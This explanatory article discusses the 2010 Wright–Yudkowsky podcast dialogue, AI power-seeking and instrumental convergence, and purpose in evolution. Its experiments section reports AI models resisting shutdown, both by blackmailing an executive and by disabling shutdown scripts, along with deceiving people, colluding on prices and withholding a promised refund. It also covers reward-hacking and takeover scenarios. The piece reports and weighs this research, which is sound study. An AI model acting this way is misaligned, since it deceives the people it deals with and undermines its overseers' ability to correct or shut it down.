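# Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robert Wright on the Nonzero podcast

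## The 2010 recording and its 2023 release

Robert Wright is an American journalist who writes about evolution, religion and technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American AI theorist, best known for arguing that machines much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In the summer of 2010 they recorded a conversation for Bloggingheads.tv, a video site Wright had co-founded. On 28 April 2023 Wright re-released it, only to paying subscribers of Nonzero, the newsletter and podcast he now runs, under the title *Golden Oldie [2010]: AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*.

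That reissue is the Yudkowsky episode in Nonzero's 2023 archive. Its date can mislead, because the conversation was nearly thirteen years old when it came out. ChatGPT did not exist when the two men spoke, and Yudkowsky had not yet called for a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI, as he did in the spring of 2023.

### The two men in 2010

Wright had written four books by then. *The Moral Animal* (1994) brought a wide readership to evolutionary psychology, which explains human feelings and habits as products of natural selection. *Nonzero* (2000), the podcast's namesake, applied game theory to history. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, but in a non-zero-sum game both can gain. For example, a fishing village and a farming village that trade will both eat better. Wright argued that living things, and later human societies, have kept finding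 ways for both sides to gain, and have grown more complex and interconnected as a result. Wright (2003), in *Technology and Interdependence*, presented this argument at the Accelerating Change Conference at Stanford, so people who worried or dreamed about runaway technology had heard from him years before the dialogue. His most recent book in 2010, about religion, had just been a Pulitzer Prize finalist when Wright and Myers (2010), in *The Evolution of God*, discussed it in front of an audience at the Carnegie Council, three months before the conversation with Yudkowsky.

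Wright came to the 2010 dialogue with a developed theory of evolution but no particular theory of AI, which he had reported on only occasionally. He had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in 1983, and he wrote *Time* magazine's cover story when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Wright admitted that he had not kept track of the field before ChatGPT. When he reread his 1984 article on AI, he found that he had got the main thing backwards by assuming that people would first work out how the mind operates and then write that understanding into a machine.

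Yudkowsky's position was nearly the opposite. PIRSA, the Perimeter Institute's archive of recorded talks, has a short biography of him alongside a 2009 television panel on robotics and evolution. It lists him as a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for AI, which did research and advocacy on self-improving AI, and as a founding director of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to extend human abilities with technology. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky had also started LessWrong, a community blog about clear thinking, and written a great deal for it. In 2008 he had argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might overtake people. MIRI published that exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Its biographical note describes Yudkowsky as the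 foremost researcher on self-improving AI, though MIRI was his employer and hardly anyone else worked on the subject at the time.

Wright told The Cognitive Revolution that in 2010 Yudkowsky was still "in transition from singularity enthusiast to doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. He added that Yudkowsky was already more doomer than not, though he did not yet sound as distraught as he does now. Wright said much the same that month to the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*. Shapira objected that Yudkowsky had changed his mind some 22 years earlier, which would be around 2004, and Wright partly conceded. Shapira is probably right, since Yudkowsky had been writing about how to keep a powerful AI friendly since 2001. Wright may be remembering a difference of tone.

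### The vocabulary

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Deep Blue does not qualify, because it played better chess than Kasparov but could do nothing else. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in other areas, such as chemistry or persuasion.

Yudkowsky expected such a machine to arrive by way of an *intelligence explosion*: rapid growth in ability as AI systems design better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name in 1965, and some simple arithmetic shows why it worried people. Say that one AI needs two years to design a better one, that its successor needs one year to do the same, and that every later generation takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to

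2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

however many generations there are. Physics would cut the series off somewhere, but a lot could happen first. Now suppose that the easy improvements run out and each generation takes twice as long as the last. Then the sum grows without limit, and progress slows to a crawl. Everything hangs on that ratio, and nobody in 2010 had measured it. Hanson's doubts in the 2008 debate were mostly of another kind. He expected growth to spread across a whole economy of competing firms and machines, and thought it unlikely that a single system would race ahead of all the rest.

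*Singularity*, the loosest of these words, here means the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways no one can predict. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann using it for a break in human history that accelerating technology seemed to be bringing closer. A forecaster in 2010 could roughly predict computer prices ten years ahead by extending a curve, but could not predict from any curve what a mind smarter than any human would invent.

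*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. If a hospital set a system the target of recording fewer cancers, the system might cut back on screening, and more patients would die even as the number fell. Somebody would eventually notice and switch the system off. Yudkowsky worried about the same kind of mistake in a machine that people could no longer switch off. In those years he used the phrase *Friendly AI* for a superintelligence built to be reliably good for humanity. "Alignment" became the usual word later.

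The last term, *optimization process*, matters most for the part of the dialogue about biology. It means anything that steers outcomes toward a narrow set of results, with or without a mind. Nearly every way of putting together bone, muscle and feather produces something that cannot fly. An engineer gets to a working wing by planning, while natural selection got to one without a plan because the animals that glided or flapped a little better left more offspring. Calling both optimization processes leaves open whether evolution has a purpose, which Wright and Yudkowsky went on to argue about.

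### Bloggingheads.tv

Wright co-founded the site in 2005, before podcasts or filmed debates had much of an audience. The format was cheap. Two people talked on the phone, each in front of their own camera, and viewers saw them together. In National Geographic's *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools*, the science writer Carl Zimmer recalled crackly mobile connections and how odd it was to stare at a lens and pretend it was somebody's head. Contributors like Zimmer were volunteers. The site reserved Saturdays for science, and Zimmer stopped taking part in 2009 after it gave one to a conversation between a creationist and a historian of science.

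The site's editors cut each dialogue into short titled segments, so visitors could see what it covered before watching. Marginal Revolution's *My Bloggingheads with Robert Wright on The Evolution of God* (2009) lists six of the segment titles, with their lengths, from the economist Tyler Cowen's 2009 conversation with Wright about religion. The six segments total about 34 minutes, including a little over three minutes for "The God Bob believes in".

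Yudkowsky was a regular there, and it is easy to mistake his other dialogues for conversations with Wright. They were with other people:

- John Horgan, a science journalist, interviewed him in 2008. It "didn't go well", Horgan wrote later in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.
- Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, was another partner. Under the LessWrong post about that one, *BHTV Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky*, a reader urged Yudkowsky to talk to Wright next, since the two would have plenty to discuss about the thesis of *Nonzero*.
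- Will Wilkinson, a political writer, appears in *BHTV Yudkowsky Wilkinson*.
- Andrew Gelman, a statistician, posted a cheerful note about his own turn, *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009), and remarked mainly on the lighting.
- Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, spent most of his on the singularity and on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Aaronson, in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, half apologised for how much the two had agreed.
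- Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, debated the singularity with him in 2010. This is the one most likely to cause confusion, because the year and much of the subject are the same.

### Dating the recording

On 7 August 2010, a LessWrong user called Liron posted a link to the Wright dialogue, and 129 comments followed. He is almost certainly the Liron Shapira who interviewed Wright in 2026. The conversation cannot have taken place long before the link was posted. Bloggingheads.tv (2010) shows that a dialogue between the linguist John McWhorter and the economist Glenn Loury was recorded on 30 July and was on the site on 2 August. If three days was the normal delay, Wright and Yudkowsky spoke at the very end of July or in the first week of August.

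Yudkowsky and Wright do not appear to have recorded anything new in 2023. The reissue has the year 2010 in its title, and Wright has used the label "Golden Oldie" for at least one other old Bloggingheads dialogue, *Golden Oldie: Iran, Hamas, and the China Problem*, which he recorded with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama in 2006. Yudkowsky is not in any of the twenty episodes in Nonzero's public feed from 30 March to 31 May 2023, or in any of the later ones up to 9 December.

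The feed is weaker evidence than it looks because it omits some subscriber-only items. The reissue itself is missing, and so is *AI and the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2023), which went to subscribers three weeks earlier. A paid recording with Yudkowsky could in principle be missing too, but Wright's own account makes that very unlikely. He brought up Yudkowsky in both of the June 2026 interviews, while promoting a book about AI risk, and both times he described one conversation. He dated it to 2010 for The Cognitive Revolution and to "15 years ago" for Shapira, which is roughly the same date. If he had also questioned Yudkowsky in 2023, when AI had suddenly become a subject of wide debate, he would surely have mentioned it.

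Listeners who remember Wright discussing AI catastrophe on the podcast in 2023 are probably thinking of a guest other than Yudkowsky. On 18 April, ten days before the reissue, Wright hosted a debate between Roko Mijic and Alexander Campbell on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Nonzero had episodes on the same subject in July with Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, and in November with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Yudkowsky still comes up on the show. A 2026 episode with Leahy, listed at Bloggingheads.tv, has an extra segment on how Yudkowsky became a doomer.

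### What survives of the conversation

The public page for the reissue gives a title, a date and a notice that the episode is for paying subscribers, but no running time or list of topics. The page for the Fukuyama reissue gives a running time of 56 minutes and lists six topics with their start times. Volunteers transcribed two of Yudkowsky's other dialogues. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced the Pigliucci transcript in January, and MIRI announced the Aaronson one in May. No transcript of the Wright dialogue seems to have followed. Shapira's 2026 interview opens with a clip of Wright and Yudkowsky greeting each other, apparently the first seconds of the 2010 recording. Those few lines may be the only part of the dialogue that anyone has published as text.

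Apart from the recording itself, there are two sources for what Wright and Yudkowsky said. One is Wright, who recalls, sixteen years later, asking why an AI with no evolutionary past would seek power at all. He also recalls that the conversation was too short for Yudkowsky to convince him, but he says more about his own questions than about Yudkowsky's answers. The other source is a LessWrong thread in which commenters who had just watched the video argued about it in detail, mainly about purpose in evolution. They were writing on a site Yudkowsky founded and in his vocabulary, but a few thought that Wright had argued better, or that Yudkowsky had never given him a proper chance to make his case.

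## Whether an AI with no evolutionary past would seek power

Wright's question about why a machine would want power comes directly from *The Moral Animal*. He told Shapira that humans have a will to power because of their evolutionary history. Our ancestors who rose in rank tended to get more food, allies and mates. Their descendants inherited whatever had made them care about rank, but a computer program has no such ancestors.

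The question depends on whether intelligence and ambition are separate things that evolution happened to combine in one species of ape. Deep Blue became better at chess than any person without becoming more ambitious, and plenty of brilliant people have no wish to run anything. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that the two are separate. The editor's preface to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, despots exist because natural selection shaped the hormones and brains of a particular primate.

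A comparison with aliens strengthens the objection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about natural selection and AI, points out that an intelligent alien would almost certainly have evolved by natural selection, so we could reasonably expect it to be selfish and hungry for dominance. An AI, by contrast, is designed by engineers. An essay also called *The Selfish Machine* describes the hopeful assumption that intelligence no longer depends on a struggle to survive and so can serve whatever goals people set. On that assumption, a machine would seek power only if someone were foolish enough to build it that way.

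Pinker has not softened his view. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, told Alexander, a blogger who had challenged him to a debate, that most of the doomers' scenarios are preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. Two months later, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opened with a scenario that Alexander had helped to write, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone. It kills people because they get in the way of its factories and solar panels, not out of a lust for dominance, so Pinker's old point about alpha males does not apply to it. Four days after that, Shermer (2026) interviewed Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*. The first question in the episode notes is whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

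### Power as a means

Yudkowsky thinks an AI with no appetite for power could still seek it because it is useful. He made the point in a 2008 paper, two years before the conversation with Wright, writing that an AI need not hate people to harm them, since they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed a similar argument that year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

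The argument needs five premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by their expected effect on some goal. It need not feel anything. A chess program protects its queen without being fond of her.
2. For nearly any goal, more resources, more running time and less interference improve the chance of success.
3. The system understands its situation well enough to work this out.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs these advantages. A strong aversion to overruling people might do so.
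5. It has a realistic chance of getting away with it.

If all of this holds, it hardly matters whether the goal is curing malaria or making paperclips. None of the premises mentions an evolved drive, so Wright's question doesn't challenge any of them. Pinker's objection works better against the assumption that nothing outweighs the advantages of power, because engineers have some influence over a system's goals. He has written that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. A reader of the political writer Richard Hanania replied that nobody has to set that goal. The reader borrowed an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, in which a machine told to settle a very hard mathematical conjecture might try to get every computer it could.

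A toy case shows how far mathematics alone can take the argument. Say an AI can end up with one of four outcomes, A, B, C or D. If it lets people shut it down, it gets A. If it stays on, it can still choose among B, C and D. Now draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each outcome has the same 1/4 chance of being the best, so

P(staying on is best) = P(A is not the best) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

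Suppose an AI can reach ninety-nine outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down. If its preferred outcome is picked at random from these, the chance that it prefers to stay on is 99/100. Nobody gave this AI a desire to survive; it usually prefers to stay on because doing so keeps more options open.

But the calculation draws the AI's goals at random, and nobody trains an AI that way. Suppose the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the trainers add a bonus of 0.5 to the value of shutting down. The chance that staying on is best then falls from 75% to about 27% (17/64). A bonus of 1 reduces it to zero. The toy agent also always picks the best outcome and faces no penalty for defying its operators. A real system that resisted might fail, and staying switched on falls far short of taking over the world.

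Alex Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The results still depend on how the problem is set up. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's newsletter, noted that nearly all agents seek power in some versions and nearly none do in others. Turner has since argued that training a system with rewards need not produce one that pursues reward.

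A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does not fit the assumptions neatly. Developers first train it to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. It may act like a careful planner in one conversation and like a character in a story in the next. Shapira, who defends Yudkowsky's position on his own podcast, uses the word "intellidynamics" for the study of what intelligent systems do, whatever their inner workings, and he treats instrumental convergence as one of its theorems. But he told Wright that it may be hard to prove for any particular language model. This is a large concession, because a theorem about ideal planners applies to a product only if the product is becoming one. Companies will pay for agents that can pursue a goal for hours without supervision, which does push products in that direction.

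### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky doubts that trainers can choose an AI's goals, so he doubts that they can simply give it harmless ones. His main reason comes from evolution, Wright's own subject. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on a single measure, roughly how many copies of their genes reached later generations. They evolved to want sex, sweet food and affection, which tended to lead to surviving children at the time. Selection could favour only what worked in those conditions, and wanting sex worked about as well as wanting to copy their genes would have. When people later invented contraception, they could have sex without having children. Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, an AI's good behaviour in training shows only that its goals, whatever they are, lead to good behaviour in training.

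Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares emphasized this analogy in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Wright discussed their case that autumn with two guests, without Yudkowsky present. He had already discussed the subject with Shapira in May 2024, spending about twelve minutes of *In Defense of AI Doomerism* on paperclips, evolution and what he still called the "will to power" question (Wright, 2024).

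On 24 September, in *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse*, Wright (2025) discussed the book's takeover scenario with David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montréal. One of their topics was whether advanced AIs would be insatiable, an important question for instrumental convergence. An AI that only has to fetch a cup of coffee would seem to have no use for vast resources. Yudkowsky's side can answer that it might never be quite certain the coffee had arrived, and that more cameras and guards would raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%. But most people who fetch coffee don't care about that last fraction of a percent, and the argument applies only to an AI that does.

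Krueger also described an alternative, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people hand over jobs and decisions to AI bit by bit, because each step saves money or trouble, until they have lost control of their institutions. Wright's old question hardly arises in this scenario, because an AI doesn't need to seek power that people are giving away.

Three weeks later, in *Rationalism and AI Doomerism*, Wright (2025) interviewed Shapira, who spoke for Yudkowsky. They spent nearly seven minutes on whether intelligence leads to power-seeking and almost twelve on Yudkowsky's Darwinian metaphor. Shapira also released the interview as Doom Debates' *Robert Wright Interrogates the Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Doom Position* (2025).

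Wright has since taken the metaphor further than Yudkowsky's argument requires, describing training as a form of evolution. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he gave the example of vision. Natural selection took a very long time to produce the neurons in the human brain that respond to edges. Artificial networks that learn to recognise images also develop edge detectors, although nobody programs them to.

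Finite Ape's *The God Test*, a review of Wright's latest book, disputes both the example and the idea. The reviewer points out that engineers modelled those image networks on the visual system and that edges are everywhere in photographs, so edge detectors were the likely result. The reviewer's more basic objection is that natural selection acts on variants that already exist, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which way to change a single model.

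Selection and gradient descent would improve a model with one adjustable number, w, in different ways. Suppose w starts at 1 and the model's error is (w − 3)². Selection would make copies with random changes, say 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, keep the 1.3 because its error is smallest, and repeat. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the error at 1, which is −4, and moves w upward, to 1.4 if the step size is 0.1. It doesn't need a population, offspring or lucky accidents. A real model has billions of such numbers, so random variation would be far too slow.

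The reviewer is right about the mechanism, but the correction doesn't refute Yudkowsky's analogy, which requires only a process that rewards behaviour regardless of the motive behind it. Gradient descent is such a process. Other differences between training and natural selection weaken the analogy more. Trainers can change the test when they dislike the results, add examples of the situations that worry them, and examine a network's internals, and natural selection could do none of this. Ancestral humans also knew nothing about genes, while a modern language model can describe in detail what its makers want. Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply to that last point that people now understand what natural selection favoured and still use contraception.

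As for Wright's original worry, training does not make models compete for mates or rank, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a primate's craving for dominance. But models learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about ambitious people, and could pick up some of the same behaviour by imitation.

### What buyers select

Wright had stopped defending his old position by the time he set out his own view of AI in *The God Test* (2026). He told Shapira that he was "no longer satisfied with my dismissal" of Yudkowsky's scenarios, because he could not find a way to refute the arguments. Geoffrey Hinton's public warning in 2023 had prompted him to reconsider them. But he still thinks Yudkowsky is too confident that an AI would develop wholly new goals of its own. He also admitted that he had found Yudkowsky annoying in 2010, and that it shows in the recording.

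Wright adds an argument that does not depend on instrumental convergence. Even if AI systems had no tendency of their own to deceive people or gather power, he argues, customers would sometimes prefer ones that did. An author whose AI agent is negotiating a book deal does not want it to admit that no other publisher has made an offer. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a company using an agent to raise revenue through social media will want one that can identify powerful people and curry favour with them. Developers competing for customers will supply such agents. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* quotes the book's conclusion that, with or without any natural tendency towards deception, "there would be a force steering them in that direction: us".

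Hendrycks (2023) had already made a similar argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*, that competition among companies and armed forces would produce agents that deceive others and gain power. Wright puts more of the responsibility on ordinary customers.

One reviewer, Bayesian Investor, accepts that this pressure exists but doesn't see why it would be a greater danger than the one Yudkowsky describes. Another, Finite Ape, thinks the pressure has had too little time to have much effect, because developers learn what users want only slowly, just as wolves took much longer than a few years to become dogs.

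The argument also has a gap, because the author wants an agent that misleads publishers but would fire one that misled the author. Similarly, people who breed guard dogs want them to bite burglars, and get rid of the ones that bite the children. Market selection of this sort could produce agents that are ruthless towards outsiders and perfectly loyal to their owners, which would be bad but would not be a case of an AI seeking power for itself.

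Some research suggests that models rewarded for cheating in training can start to cheat more generally, as Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Wright. Anthropic's remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this one exercise. The cheating then spreads less, apparently because the model no longer has to see itself as a cheater. If this is right, a customer who rewards an agent for being sly with other people may end up with one that is sly with everyone.

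### Experiments on AI models

Wright says that evidence from laboratories and real use has now supported Yudkowsky's view to an impressive extent. Publishers Weekly's review of *The God Test*, which found the book "intriguing but unconvincing", mentions two of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded people online that it was not a robot so that they would solve CAPTCHA puzzles for it, and Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

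The blackmail result is the better documented of the two. *Agentic Misalignment*, a paper by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that Anthropic published in June 2025, tested sixteen models from several developers by giving them control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

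The main criticism is that the set-up is contrived. The emails present the threat alongside a means of escape and leave few alternatives, so a model may just be continuing the story. Lynch and colleagues raised this problem and said they knew of no such behavior in real use. They also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, against 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. That counts against the idea that the model was only acting out a story, though what a model writes about its own beliefs is unreliable evidence.

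Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran a simpler shutdown experiment at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models disabled the shutdown script and carried on, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In the worst case this happened in 97% of runs.

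Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Schlatter and colleagues also found that wording made a great difference. So the experiment is little evidence of a will to survive. But instrumental convergence predicts that a machine will stay on because it has a job to finish, and Yudkowsky's argument requires no more than that. It is still reassuring that a clearer instruction changed the result so easily.

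As an example of collusion, Wright cites an older study in which two language models ran rival firms. They were told to make as much money as possible and were free to talk to each other, and they ended up fixing prices. A more recent example is from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, competing against three other models, had persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items. In the single-player version, Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, partly by promising a customer a refund and not sending it.

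However, Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the model showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation. Labenz told Wright on The Cognitive Revolution that he had asked someone at Anthropic about such behaviour. The person gave a similar explanation, saying that the scenario looks like a test and that its prompts resemble the ones Anthropic uses to tell a model that cheating is allowed. But the same person thought that training models in long, competitive simulations that reward deception probably would cause trouble. Labenz expects companies to come under heavy economic pressure to train models this way.

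## Whether evolution has a purpose

According to a listener who commented on LessWrong, Wright claimed late in the 2010 dialogue that a higher optimization process had created natural selection for a purpose. His view differs from creationism because he accepts Darwin's theory in full. In *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, Wright (2016) called natural selection "the only engine of evolution". He wants to know where natural selection itself came from.

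### From the squirrel to the biosphere

Wright begins with the theologian William Paley, who argued in 1802 that anyone who finds a watch in a field should infer a watchmaker, while a stone needs no such explanation. Paley thought animals were like the watch and concluded that God had designed them. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins replied that natural selection had designed them, but he agreed with Paley that living things need a special kind of explanation. Wright sees no reason to ask only whether individual animals need such an explanation. Like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he uses "design" and "purpose" in a loose sense that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, natural selection designed the squirrel, and the squirrel's purpose is to pass on its genes.

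Wright finds signs of design in how a squirrel develops as well as in the finished animal. He thinks a time-lapse film of life on Earth would look strikingly similar to the squirrel's development.

| | A squirrel | Life on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A fertilised egg | The first self-replicating matter |
| Division of labour | Cells become muscle, lung and brain | Plants supply oxygen to animals, which supply carbon dioxide to plants |
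| Control | A brain governs the body | People and their information networks start to govern the biosphere |
| What set it up | Natural selection | Unknown |

Wright calls these networked people a *global brain*, though he admits it sometimes governs badly. He credits Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, with predicting it decades before the internet.

The obvious objection is that biological and technological evolution already explain the biosphere. Wright answers that we also know how an egg physically turns into a squirrel, and can still ask why such eggs exist. He suspects that the first life on Earth was a seed in much the same sense, but he thinks the evidence is much weaker than it is for the squirrel, partly because there is only one biosphere to study.

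Metanexus' *Nonzero*, Wright's summary of his book, gives another version of the argument. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite suggested that a purposeful thing keeps heading for its goal when conditions change. A river also does that when it flows around a hill, so Wright adds the requirement that the thing adjust by processing information, as a plant does when it turns towards the light. He imagines a very long-lived alien who "prunes" the tree of life. If she killed everything that flies, flight would eventually evolve again. Genes spread or disappear depending on their surroundings, which Wright counts as processing information, so evolution passes his test.

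The test seems too easy to pass. If half the bakeries in a city closed, bread prices would rise and new bakeries would open. The bakers would have their own purposes, even though nobody gave one to the bread supply as a whole. Likewise, flight evolves again because it benefits the particular animals that fly, so the biosphere doesn't have to be aiming at it.

Wright also appeals to consciousness. If feelings have no effect on behaviour, as he thinks much of behavioural science assumes, natural selection would not have favoured them. Yet without them nothing would matter to anyone, and he finds it suggestive that something apparently optional gives life its meaning. But feelings do affect behaviour, because people talk about them. Wright grants this and speculates that feelings began to affect behaviour once humans could talk about them. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked how something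 with no influence could suddenly acquire it, Wright had no clear answer.

### Direction, purpose and goodness

Evolution could have a direction without having a purpose. Dennett thought that natural selection was fairly likely to produce an intelligent species sooner or later, but that nothing had set it up to do so. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought creatures as clever as us were a fluke. He explained the rise in complexity as drift, since life began about as simple as it could be and had room to change only towards greater complexity.

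Complexity can increase even when no step favours it. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at level zero, the simplest possible. At each step, a lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that one at zero stays there instead of moving down. After three steps, there are on average 375 lineages at level zero, 375 at level one, 125 at level two and 125 at level three. The mean level has risen from 0 to 1, and the most complex lineages have reached level 3.

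Wright's best reply is that eyes and flight have evolved many times, so selection does seem to favour some results. His case for direction in human history has also impressed readers who are not biologists, including Fukuyama, who in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose* called that part of *Nonzero* "astonishingly effective".

A purpose wouldn't have to come from a god. In a December 2016 New York Times essay, Wright borrowed a thought experiment from the biologist W. D. Hamilton in which aliens seed the Earth and watch the results for entertainment. Wright also likes a variant of the physicist Lee Smolin's suggestion that universes might reproduce through black holes. In the variant, intelligent beings learn to make black holes, so universes that tend to produce intelligence leave more offspring. Intelligence would then have a purpose in Wright's loose sense, even though no mind had intended it.

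A designer wouldn't have to be kind, either, since evolution works through enormous amounts of suffering and death. In *Does Evolution Have a "Higher Purpose"?*, Horgan complained that Wright's book on religion never addresses this problem. Wright had at least conceded it in his summary of *Nonzero*, writing that an all-powerful and perfectly good God is the hardest kind to find evidence for.

### Yudkowsky's mindless optimizer

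Without a transcript of the dialogue, the best guide to Yudkowsky's view is his earlier writing. "An Alien God", his 2007 essay, describes evolution as a powerful optimization process with no mind or foresight. Foxes are good at catching rabbits, and rabbits are good at escaping foxes, so a single designer of both would seem to have conflicting aims. Natural selection easily explains this conflict, because fox genes and rabbit genes spread for separate reasons.

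Yudkowsky probably told Wright something similar. A listener recalled a claim that the biosphere doesn't act as if it had a goal, because its parts are in conflict. The listener also remembered that when Wright was told evolution has no purpose, he asked how anyone could know that.

Wright could have given a better answer, which he had given Dennett years earlier, that waste and competition don't rule out design because many cell lines die out in a developing body. But nearly all the cells in an embryo carry the same genes, so a cell that dies to shape a hand helps copies of its own genes survive, while the rabbit gets no comparable benefit from being eaten.

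It is hard to think of a fossil that could settle the matter. Wright and Yudkowsky agree about how natural selection works, so they expect the same extinctions, arms races and badly designed backs. They differ over what, if anything, came before it. Bayes' rule shows how much the direction of evolution could tell us about that:

odds of a set-up, given direction = prior odds × P(direction if set up) / P(direction if not)

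Suppose the prior odds that something set evolution up are 1 to 1,000, and that the probability of evolution having a direction is 0.9 if something did and 0.3 if nothing did. Observing direction then triples the odds to 3 to 1,000. But Wright argues in *Nonzero* that natural selection, given enough time, was almost bound to produce intelligence unaided. If he is right, the second probability is also about 0.9, and the odds stay at about 1 to 1,000. His argument for direction therefore weakens direction as evidence of purpose.

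Wright can avoid this objection by asking why the universe contains such a productive process at all. Answering that requires an estimate of how often unplanned universes would contain one, and nobody has one. Discovering other inhabited planets would help show whether evolution has a direction, because we could see how often life leads to intelligence. Evidence of purpose would have to be something else, such as an unmistakable sign that somebody had planted the first cells.

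### The anthropic reply

The listener who reported Wright's claim about a higher optimization process said he had sided with Wright towards the end, but thought Wright had misidentified the process. The listener instead proposed *anthropic selection*, the idea that observers can find themselves only in places that can produce observers.

Suppose life begins on a million planets and leads to intelligence on only one. Every historian would live on that planet and look back on billions of years of events that led to historians. They would see the same thing if intelligence were common, or if somebody had arranged for it to evolve. So we can infer very little from our own past about how likely intelligence was to evolve. The commenter suspected that it was very unlikely, because life on Earth had used about half its available time before intelligence appeared, and even then may have needed an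 asteroid to hit at the right time.

This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence had to come from somewhere special, provided the universe is big enough to include many places where intelligence never arose. It doesn't explain the global brain, which Wright also points to, because observers existed long before the internet. A fairly ordinary explanation for the global brain is enough, which is that people build networks when trading and talking are useful to them.

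Another commenter was willing to say that anthropic selection could confer purpose, much as natural selection does in Wright's loose sense. However, natural selection builds squirrels by accumulating small improvements, while anthropic selection only picks out the planets that have observers.

### The dispute with Dennett

Wright interviewed Dennett on video in 2003 and later rebroadcast the conversation as *On Consciousness, Free Will, and Purpose*. After a long comparison between evolution and a growing organism, Wright asked whether finding similar properties in evolution would count at all in favour of design. Dennett said, "Yeah, I guess," and Wright claimed to have won the argument. Wright then wrote in an article for the religion website Beliefnet that Dennett had said life shows signs of a higher purpose.

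Dennett called this ridiculous in The Dish's *FROM DANIEL DENNETT* (2004). He had agreed only that *if* evolution had the properties of a developing embryo, that would be evidence of purpose, and he had insisted all along that it lacks them. The Panda's Thumb's *Gotcha!...?* (2004) printed the exchange and a longer email from Dennett to Wright. The transcript supports Dennett, because Wright's question was plainly conditional. Wright's article claimed that Dennett had granted the "if" earlier in the interview, but thinking that intelligence was likely to evolve, as Dennett did, is very different from thinking that the biosphere grows like an embryo.

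Dennett's email also identified the weak point in the analogy. An embryo develops reliably because natural selection acted on countless earlier embryos, but there is no evidence that anything similar happened to natural selection itself, and Earth's biosphere has no known ancestors. Smolin's reproducing universes would fill this gap, which may be why Wright keeps returning to them, but they remain a conjecture.

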